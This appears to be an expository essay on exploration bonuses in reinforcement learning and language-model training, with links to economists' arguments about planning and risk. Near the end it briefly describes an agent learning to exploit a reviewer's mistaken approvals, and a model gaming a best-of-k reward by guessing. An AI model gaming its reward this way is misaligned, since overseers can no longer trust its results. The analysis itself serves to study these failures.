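Atari games differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a bonus helps in one and not in another. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* uses three small environments in which the researchers could change one thing at a time. They tested two bonuses for novelty within an attempt, each with the same weight throughout, on five networks with memory and one without, and ran each combination ten times.

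In the first environment, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further next time. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with the per-step bonus. GRU is an older type of memory network, and RetNet is a newer one.

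| Task reward | GRU | RetNet | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 14 → 18 | 16 → 56 | 6 → 0 |
| Success, with a small penalty for leaving the path | 0 → 17 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 0 |
| Success, plus progress along the path | 31 → 18 | 75 → 61 | 5 → 1 |
| Success, plus returning to familiar squares | 3 → 18 | 7 → 55 | 1 → 0 |

The bonus helped only agents that could remember what they found. It lowered the success of both networks with memory when the task reward already guided them along the path, probably because a reward for novelty at every step distracted them. The reward for returning to familiar squares was just as frequent but made the bonus more useful, so frequent rewards alone did not make the bonus unnecessary.

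In the penalty row, the penalty was tiny and did not change the best policy, which never leaves the path. Yet without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe and never reached the goal. Both bonuses got the agents with memory to explore again, although one of them added only about 0.3 times the penalty per step. So a bonus does not always have to outweigh the penalty for exploring.

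In the second environment, the agent has to look at an object near the start and remember it when choosing a turn at the end. Without a bonus, three of the networks succeeded about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The same bonus raised their success rates to between 91 and 98 per cent. In the third environment, the agent watches a fixed sequence of symbols and repeats it backwards. It can't influence what it sees, so there is nothing to explore, and the bonus made no substantial difference.

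### Training language models on checkable answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If only the final answer earns a reward, the task is a version of the corridor with thousands of choices in each room and often more than one route to the reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way of training a model on several scored answers to the same problem. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the method compares each answer with the others:

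advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

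This reward does not encourage the model to keep several good methods. If two methods work equally well but the model happens to use one more often, that one also produces more successes. Over many rounds it can replace the other, even on problems where the other would have been better.

To detect this loss of variety, researchers report both the average success rate of a single attempt and pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never. Its average success rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent, but its pass@8 falls from 94 to 50 per cent.

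Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Count Counts*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics with GRPO for 120 steps, then continued to 260. Across six problem sets, the average success rate of a single attempt rose slightly, from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, but the share of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts (8 to 256, depending on the problem set) fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent.

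### New solutions or sharper old ones

This loss of variety is part of a dispute over what the training achieves. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts, the untrained ones solved more problems.

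Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that an untrained model often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models still did better than the untrained ones. Luck can matter when models have hundreds of attempts. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times on each problem would solve about 23 per cent of them.

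Mingjie Liu and colleagues objected that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model for much longer on a wider range of problems, and it could then solve some problems that it had failed on every attempt before this training.

Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 70.0 to 76.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, but lowered it from 53.3 to 50.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to two problems gained and one lost. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 50.4 to 64.0 per cent.

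They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write database queries and tested it on databases unlike those used in training. The table gives the percentage of queries it got right.

| Model | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.0 | 94.6 |
| GRPO | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| GRPO with a count-based bonus | 78.0 | 85.6 |

The loss is large here, and luck is a less likely explanation because a random guess rarely produces a working query. The bonus recovered some of the lost variety, but the trained model still solved fewer problems within 16 attempts than it had before training.

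The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so in principle it could already produce any solution. But if training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has for practical purposes found something new. The results so far suggest that training can do this, but can also remove solutions the model used to find. Both effects may differ in much larger models.

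### Counting in text

A long answer almost never occurs twice word for word, so ordinary counts are as useless here as they are for a robot's camera images. Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, estimates counts with random coin flips. Each time a situation occurs, the program flips a coin worth +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the result. The network can't predict individual flips, so it learns their average for that situation. After n flips, the square of that average has an expected value of 1/n, which is 1 after one occurrence and 0.01 after a hundred. The program uses 20 coins at once to make the estimate steadier, and the network gives similar estimates for similar pieces of text.

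The method takes advantage of the fact that writing, unlike acting in the world, involves no outside randomness. When a model adds a token to a text, the result is exactly the old text plus that token, so the only uncertainty is about the reward. But a language model can still produce its own version of the static behind Door B by writing strange characters or irrelevant text.

To prevent such aimless exploration, the researchers restrict the bonus in several ways:

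1. Within each answer, they keep the bonus only for the most novel tokens, the top 30 per cent in mathematics.
2. They keep only runs of neighbouring novel tokens, because an isolated one is more likely to be noise.
3. They remove the bonus for text that has nothing to do with the solution, such as meaningless repetition, rare characters, and computer code in problems that the model has to solve without running any.
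4. They limit the effect on the advantage. A right answer's advantage can rise by at most half, and a wrong answer's negative advantage can shrink by at most half.

The fourth limit keeps a wrong answer from becoming attractive just because it is unusual. But if all the answers to a problem are wrong, their advantages are zero, so half of each advantage is also zero and the bonus has no effect. The bonus can help the model find better or more varied solutions to problems it sometimes solves, but it can't directly help with problems the model has never solved, where an exploration bonus is most needed.

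The table shows the mathematical model's average results over the six sets of problems after the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Training | Average success (%) | Solved within k attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| Full method | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| Without the filter for irrelevant text | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| Without the first two filters | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| Bonus added separately to each token | 39.3 | 63.2 |

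The full method improved both measures by only about two points. The gains were slightly larger with a more advanced training method in place of GRPO. The bonus did more harm than good without the filter for irrelevant text. The researchers say this filter can vary from task to task, and it clearly must, because computer code is a distraction in a mathematics problem without tools but is the answer in a programming problem. The filter's designer doesn't need to know the solution but does need to know what a relevant attempt looks like.

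### Bonuses that favoured familiar answers

A program cannot check the answers to many of the questions people ask language models. In training from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. The language model is then trained to maximise this score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. It will rarely try answers that are unlikely under the reference model, so people may never judge them.

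Several groups tried to correct this with an exploration bonus. They trained the reward model to agree with people's choices while also maximizing the highest total reward, after the penalty, that any policy could achieve. They hoped this would make the reward model optimistic about answers nobody had compared. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that with the usual penalty, this bonus doesn't change which policies the training produces.

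People's choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so the reward model can add 1 to the score of every answer to a question and still fit all the choices. This raises the highest achievable total by 1, which the bonus rewards, but it doesn't make unfamiliar answers score any better relative to familiar ones.

With other common penalties, the bonus does have an effect, but in the wrong direction. The strength with which it raises an answer's probability is proportional to

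(reference probability / current probability)^(1 − α),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the penalty. Suppose the current model gives two answers a probability of 1 per cent each, while the reference model gives the first 10 per cent and the second 0.1 per cent. With α at 0, the bonus pushes the familiar answer up a hundred times as strongly as the unfamiliar one. With α at 1/2, it does so ten times as strongly.

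Li and colleagues therefore propose a test for any such bonus: it should favor an answer more strongly the less often earlier models have produced it. They construct a family of bonuses that pass, and report that models trained with these generally did better than models trained without a bonus. In practice, they treat an answer as unexplored if the reference model rarely gives it. But a reference model also rarely gives nonsense, so passing the test does not make a bonus useful, and people still have to judge the unfamiliar answers.

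The earlier bonuses made this mistake even though they came from the same principle of optimism that works for slot machines. A designer who trusted the principle without working out what the formula did would have rewarded the answers her model already gave.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another way to encourage variety is to score several attempts together and count only the best. For problems with a right answer, this means training the model on pass@k directly. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

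pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A small increase in p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, raises the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With eight attempts, the factor is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts, 0.06 for one it solves half the time, and less than a millionth for one it solves nine times in ten. The model therefore gains most from improving on problems it almost always fails, and almost nothing from improving on those it can already solve.

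One way to do this is to credit each attempt with how much it raised the best score in its group. If only one of eight attempts is right, it gets a credit of 1, but if two are right, neither gets any, because the group would have succeeded with the other one alone.

The reward also encourages variety without anyone having to define it. Suppose the model knows two methods, one that always solves half of the problems and another that always solves the other half, but can't tell which method a problem needs. If it always uses the first method, it solves half of the problems however many attempts it has. If it picks a method at random each time, it still solves half of the problems on average with one attempt, but 99.6 per cent with eight. An ordinary reward gives both policies the same average score, while a reward for the best of eight attempts gives the second a much higher one.

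Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis developed a training method of this kind in 2025. They reported that larger values of k helped a model solve harder problems, including some sets on which ordinary training made no progress. They reported that lowering k later in training improved the model's single attempts as well. Like the ordinary reward, this one still requires at least one successful attempt.

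More generally, rewarding the best of k attempts favors variance. A strategy that always scores 0.6 also scores 0.6 as the best of eight. One that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0 averages only 0.3, but its best of eight attempts averages 0.94. This preference is right if failures are harmless and somebody can pick out the best attempt. If a user sees only one answer, the model has learned a strategy that scores worse on average.

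At the three doors, the same reward would make an agent that knows the corridor choose the mild hatch, even though this halves its average reward. The corridor earns it 1 on every attempt, so its best of eight there is also 1. Eight tries at the mild hatch have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one win of 50, so the best of eight averages 3.9.

This particular gamble can't arise when every score is 0 or 1, because no lucky answer can score more than a right one. For a single problem, whatever raises the chance of success in one attempt also raises it in eight. But a model can still collect the reward by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90 per cent of the time. A designer who uses this reward therefore needs a checker that can distinguish a solution from a lucky guess.

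### What had to be tuned

The general idea carries over well across tasks. Rewarding what is rare in the agent's experience helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, on the invisible path, in mathematics and in database queries, and the bonus itself did not contain the solution in any of them. The bonus's weight, β, did not carry over, even within one game. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 for their pseudo-counts. Taïga and colleagues used the same kind of density model with a different learner, and found that 0.0005 worked best in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0.0001 in a set of easier games. When they replaced the density model with a neural network, the best value was 0.1.

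The right weight also depends on the agent's memory. On the invisible path, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports that raising the weight about tenfold increased one network's success rate from 30 to 47.5 per cent but lowered another's from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used a maximum weight of 0.4 with GRPO in mathematics, 0.2 with the more advanced training method and 0.1 for database queries. They reduced the weight during training in each case.

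Designers usually find such values by trying several and keeping the one that earns the most task reward. They don't need to know where the reward is, but they need an agent that finds some of it during the trials and enough compute to run them. To choose β for their first pseudo-count bonus in one game, Taïga and colleagues compared eight values, with five runs of 200 million frames for each. That comes to 8 billion frames, or about four years of continuous play.

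## Whether a learning agent's designer is in the planner's position

Mises and Hayek's argument that a planner cannot reward initiative without also rewarding gambling rests on four premises, and most of them fail for someone who trains an agent in a simulator. A planner who tried forty rules for financing coal mines would ruin many mines, whereas Taïga and colleagues' forty tuning runs used only computing time.

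### The planner's premises in a simulator

The argument begins with a planner who does not know what the manager knows about a venture's prospects. A designer usually doesn't start with this disadvantage, because a new agent knows nothing about the corridor that she doesn't. Whatever it learns later comes from experience that her program can record. She may be unable to read what a trained neural network has learned, and a language model starts with knowledge that nobody has listed. But she can put either one in any situation and watch what it does, which tells her a lot as long as it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

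The next premise is that the planner sees only what managers promise and what their ventures return. In a simulator, a designer can also record every step, go back to an earlier one and let the agent choose again. She would see when a high score came from one lucky win at the hatch. Foster and Young's theorem about unskilled fund managers assumes that pay depends on returns alone, so it does not apply to a designer who also checks how the agent earned them.

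The third premise, that returns do not separate judgement from luck, depends on how many returns the designer sees. One try at the mild hatch returns 50 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 5. After 1,000 resets, her estimate of the mean has a standard error of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16. The estimate will usually lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and it will reach the corridor's 1 only about once in 300 such tests. If she has only a single try that she cannot repeat, she sees either 0, which a worthless hatch would also give, or 50, which a hatch that always returns 50 would also give.

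She can tolerate the failures, but she still has to count them. If she counted only the ten or so successful attempts, the hatch would appear to yield 50 every time.

The last premise is that the manager does not bear the loss when a venture fails. An agent has no property either, but the designer's program computes its reward, so she can subtract 100 for a failure as easily as she can add 100 for a success. The agent cannot escape the loss, as a manager might, by resigning, going bankrupt or opening a second fund under another name. But the designer must decide which losses to count. If she trains the agent to maximise the reward of each attempt separately, a failure at the severe hatch carries no penalty, because the attempts it prevents do not appear in any attempt's return. An agent that has not learned the corridor will then prefer the severe hatch, at 0.5 a try, to both other doors.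 A bonus for trying new things makes this worse, as Mises feared profit-sharing would, because the agent receives the bonus but the damage is not subtracted from its reward.

So a designer who can reset the environment can tolerate the losses that come from rewarding variance, for example by rewarding only the best of several attempts. This may send the agent through the mild hatch a thousand times and lose 500 points of simulated reward, which nobody was going to use. She learns what the hatch is worth and then trains the agent she will release on its average reward. She can study the severe hatch just as easily, if she included it in the simulator, because she restarts the program after each of the 990 or so failures. An agent that follows the same reward in a single real run will probably lose everything on its first try.

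### Why regret guarantees fail when there are traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to show that no learning rule can remove this danger by itself. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b traps the agent in a state where the reward is always 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in and must act before it has learned anything. If its first action is b with probability x, its expected loss over T steps is about x × T in the first environment and (1 − x) × T in the second. The larger of these is at least T/2, so in one of the two environments its average loss per step never falls below a half.

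Proofs of low regret, such as those for confidence-bound bonuses, usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, by restarting the agent, or by ignoring the later effects of past mistakes. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps is acceptable in a video game, but not for a program that controls a spacecraft or assists in surgery, if no simulation captures all the details that matter.

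### The theorem about curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a much weaker guarantee is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position, even if that position is a trap. The strong form of the definition requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. In this setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the environment never resets.

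The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. The three-door example satisfies it because, if a win of 50 counts as 1, the prize at the end of the corridor counts as only 0.02.

Under this assumption, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous must have lost much of its normal ability.

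The main step of the proof shows that, in any situation that keeps recurring, such an agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it tries one only finitely many times, say ten. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never makes the eleventh try, it has the same experience in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment, it could get a value of 1 each time the situation recurs, but under the No Heaven assumption the value it does get stays below 1 by some margin. Because this gap never closes, the agent is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.

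If trying one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the agent's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1/1,000, that limit is about 37 per cent after a thousand tries and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. At the severe hatch, where ε is 99/100, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of surviving its first try.

This imaginary heaven forces the agent to keep exploring, whereas the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior deters it from exploring. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

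The theorem does not specify how soon the agent will come to harm, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. A Bayesian agent without that guarantee can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which it gives 1 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that moment never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that receiving 1 forever has a value of 1, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is only 1 in 103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the larger reward, but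 Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour. A designer who wants an agent to stop like this has to give it a prior under which the larger reward is unlikely enough.

### Limits on where the agent may explore

Cohen and colleagues list methods that researchers have proposed for safe exploration. Some allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state, and others allow only actions likely to lead to states similar to those it has already seen. The designer doesn't need to know which exploration is valuable, but she must supply a way to judge, before the agent acts, whether it can get back, or which states count as similar. If her measure of similarity compares images, the method will allow the agent through a hatch that looks like the other doors.

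Other methods penalize risk or limit the variance of the agent's future reward. These require less knowledge but can make the agent behave like Hayek's timid manager. Suppose a harmless hatch gave a reward of 50 one time in ten. Its mean reward of 5 would make it the best door by far, but its variance would be 225, about nine times that of the hatch that gives 50 once in a hundred tries. Any variance limit strict enough to rule out the worse hatch would rule out the better one too. The mild and severe hatches also have the same variance within a single attempt, because both give 50 equally often.

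### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can leave dangerous exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, but sometimes it lets a mentor act instead. It defers more often when it expects to learn more by watching.

If an agent discounts future reward in the usual way, its probability of deferring to the mentor provably goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The first result follows because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep gaining information at a steady rate forever. The second follows because the agent comes to predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and would change its behaviour if its own policy were earning less.

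The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and about a fifth were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. So a poor mentor can be enough, but the researchers had given this one the knowledge that mattered most, the locations of the traps.

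Kosoy proves a regret bound for a similar arrangement. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor, and it acts alone only when the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. In the pair of environments with exchanged actions, a single delegation is enough, because the advisor's choice shows which action is safe.

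The bound covers a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on its regret becomes 8 times as large and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. So the bound on its average loss per step shrinks, even though there are traps. The agent also needs to delegate less and less often, whereas Mises thought that a manager who had to ask a committee for approval would lose his initiative.

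At the three doors, an advisor who avoids the severe hatch and otherwise chooses at random meets both conditions, because a wrong turn in the corridor only ends the attempt. He needs to know only which mistakes are permanent, and can be as ignorant as the designer of how to reach the prize.

Kosoy argues that the necessary knowledge exists for any task that a person can accomplish, but it may not exist for a task that nobody has accomplished. A mentor may also avoid a danger without recognising it. Cohen and colleagues note that people would never carry out some long, unfamiliar sequences of actions, yet might not see the danger if an agent proposed them. They guarantee only that Mentee explores safely, so it may still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief.

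### Bonuses that count what the agent spends

Many losses are irreversible but not fatal. A robot with a dead battery can do nothing until somebody recharges it. *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which an agent cannot replenish its resources during an attempt. In one, a car has to deliver goods to the top of a hill, but the agent has to discover that the hilltop is the destination. With three standard learning methods, the car reached the top but had already unloaded everything lower down, so the agent could not discover what unloading at the top would achieve.

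Their bonus multiplies an ordinary bonus for surprise by a factor that falls as the supply runs down:

bonus = surprise × (amount left + α) / (starting amount + α).

Suppose the agent starts with ten parcels and α is 2.5. The factor is 1 when the agent still has all ten, 0.6 when it has five and 0.2 when it has none. An agent that throws its parcels away early therefore earns less for everything new it sees afterwards.

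On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot delivers goods, agents with this bonus earned an average return of 11.13 after 100,000 steps. None of the six competing methods exceeded 5.65 after a million steps. Multiplying the bonus's two parts was important. When the researchers instead added a separate reward for saving resources, agents on this task struggled to outperform random ones, partly because the two rewards could differ greatly in scale.

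The designer has to know which resource matters and how much is left at any moment, and she has to choose α to suit how scarce it is, but she does not have to know the destination. Wang and colleagues set α to a quarter of the starting amount for goods but two and a half times the starting amount for electricity, which every movement uses. With the electricity setting, the factor is still 0.71 when the battery is empty.

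Treating the agent's life as a resource with a starting amount of 1 would not handle the severe hatch well. The factor depends on what the agent has before it acts, so the fatal try earns the full bonus, and only later bonuses are at risk. The agent also has to learn from experience how its actions use up the resource. It can learn this about parcels because every attempt starts with a new supply, but it would have to lose its one life to learn what the hatch does.

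### Results that come late or are hard to judge

Even when nothing irreversible happens, a designer may see too few results to tell judgement from luck. If each try at the mild hatch takes a month to show its result, a thousand tries in sequence would take 83 years. The true mean is 0.5 a try, but after 20 tries there is an 82 per cent chance that the agent has won nothing and the hatch looks worthless. Otherwise the agent has won at least once, and the hatch appears to yield at least 2.5 a try, more than the prize. A hundred agents working in parallel could finish a thousand tries in ten months, but only if there are a hundred separate hatches and somebody can bear the losses.

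Delay also weakens the task reward relative to the exploration bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 now, so an immediate bonus of 0.001 counts more than twenty times as much. The designer can raise the discount factor to 0.999, which makes the late reward worth 0.37, but she has to know roughly how long the reward takes to arrive.

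She may try to shorten the wait by rewarding early signs of success, such as a promising laboratory test for a drug whose benefits will take ten years to confirm. She then needs to know that the early sign predicts the later result. A long wait is also a problem for a contract like Manso's, which tolerates early failure because a later success will show whether the manager was exploring. If that success would come only after the contract ends, the contract cannot reward it.

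More repetitions do not help when the judge is unreliable. Suppose an agent proposes 100 research ideas, of which one is good, and a reviewer approves the good one along with 5 per cent of the others. Only about one approved idea in six is good. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes every time, a thousand reviews will not reveal them, and an agent trained on his approvals will learn to produce more ideas of the kind he wrongly approves. The designer can still inspect every step the agent took, but she needs some knowledge of the subject to judge whether those steps made sense.

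### Whether AI changes the case against planning

Some supporters of planning would like to give the planner a simulator too. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* traces the idea back to Lange, whose planning board was to find prices by trial and error. Because this is slow, costly and dangerous in a real economy, later writers proposed testing production plans on a computer. If this worked, the planner could see a thousand mines fail in simulation before opening a real one.

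Martinelli argues that no AI can make central planning work, because planning removes the people who set new goals. He distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that only respond to conditions, such as a speed camera; those that find their own way to a given goal, such as a chess program; and those that generate new goals. He places only individual human beings in the last group, and argues that entrepreneurs drive the economy by setting goals that nobody had specified. Governments and AI systems take their goals from members, programmers, data or users, so he concludes that a planned economy that relies on them cannot keep up with change.

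Martinelli's examples make this line hard to draw. An entrepreneur who buys gold before an inflation, or sells a house in the country to let a flat in London, is choosing a new means to an old goal, profit. Martinelli calls such aims proxy goals. Learning agents also acquire intermediate goals that nobody wrote down, as Singh and colleagues' hungry agent did when it practised opening empty boxes. Martinelli responds to the suggestion that a future general AI might set its own goals by saying it is reasonable to assume such a system is impossible in principle. This is a large assumption, because his argument is supposed to hold whatever AI can do.

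Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Hayek thought that decisions should stay with people on the spot because their local knowledge could not travel. In a model of a headquarters and two local managers, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig confirm that managers should own the assets they work with as long as this is true. But AI can turn much local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process far more data than any human director. Central ownership is then better whenever

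λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise a fifth of it alone, λ has to exceed 1.6.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local decision-makers. An independent restaurant owner with a capable AI, for example, might no longer need a chain's headquarters for its knowledge of marketing and supply. He also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about command economies. The economist Sinclair Davidson likewise argues that AI does not make central planning viable, although it helps people process more information than they could alone.

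This dispute is mostly about knowledge somebody already has, such as which customers like peppermint ice cream, but Mises and Hayek's argument about risk concerns ventures whose results nobody knows yet. An untried engine has no sales records for an AI to learn from, and a simulation of its sales would rest on the programmer's guesses. The planner would still have to build the engine to find out whether it would sell, and he could not recover the money if it failed.
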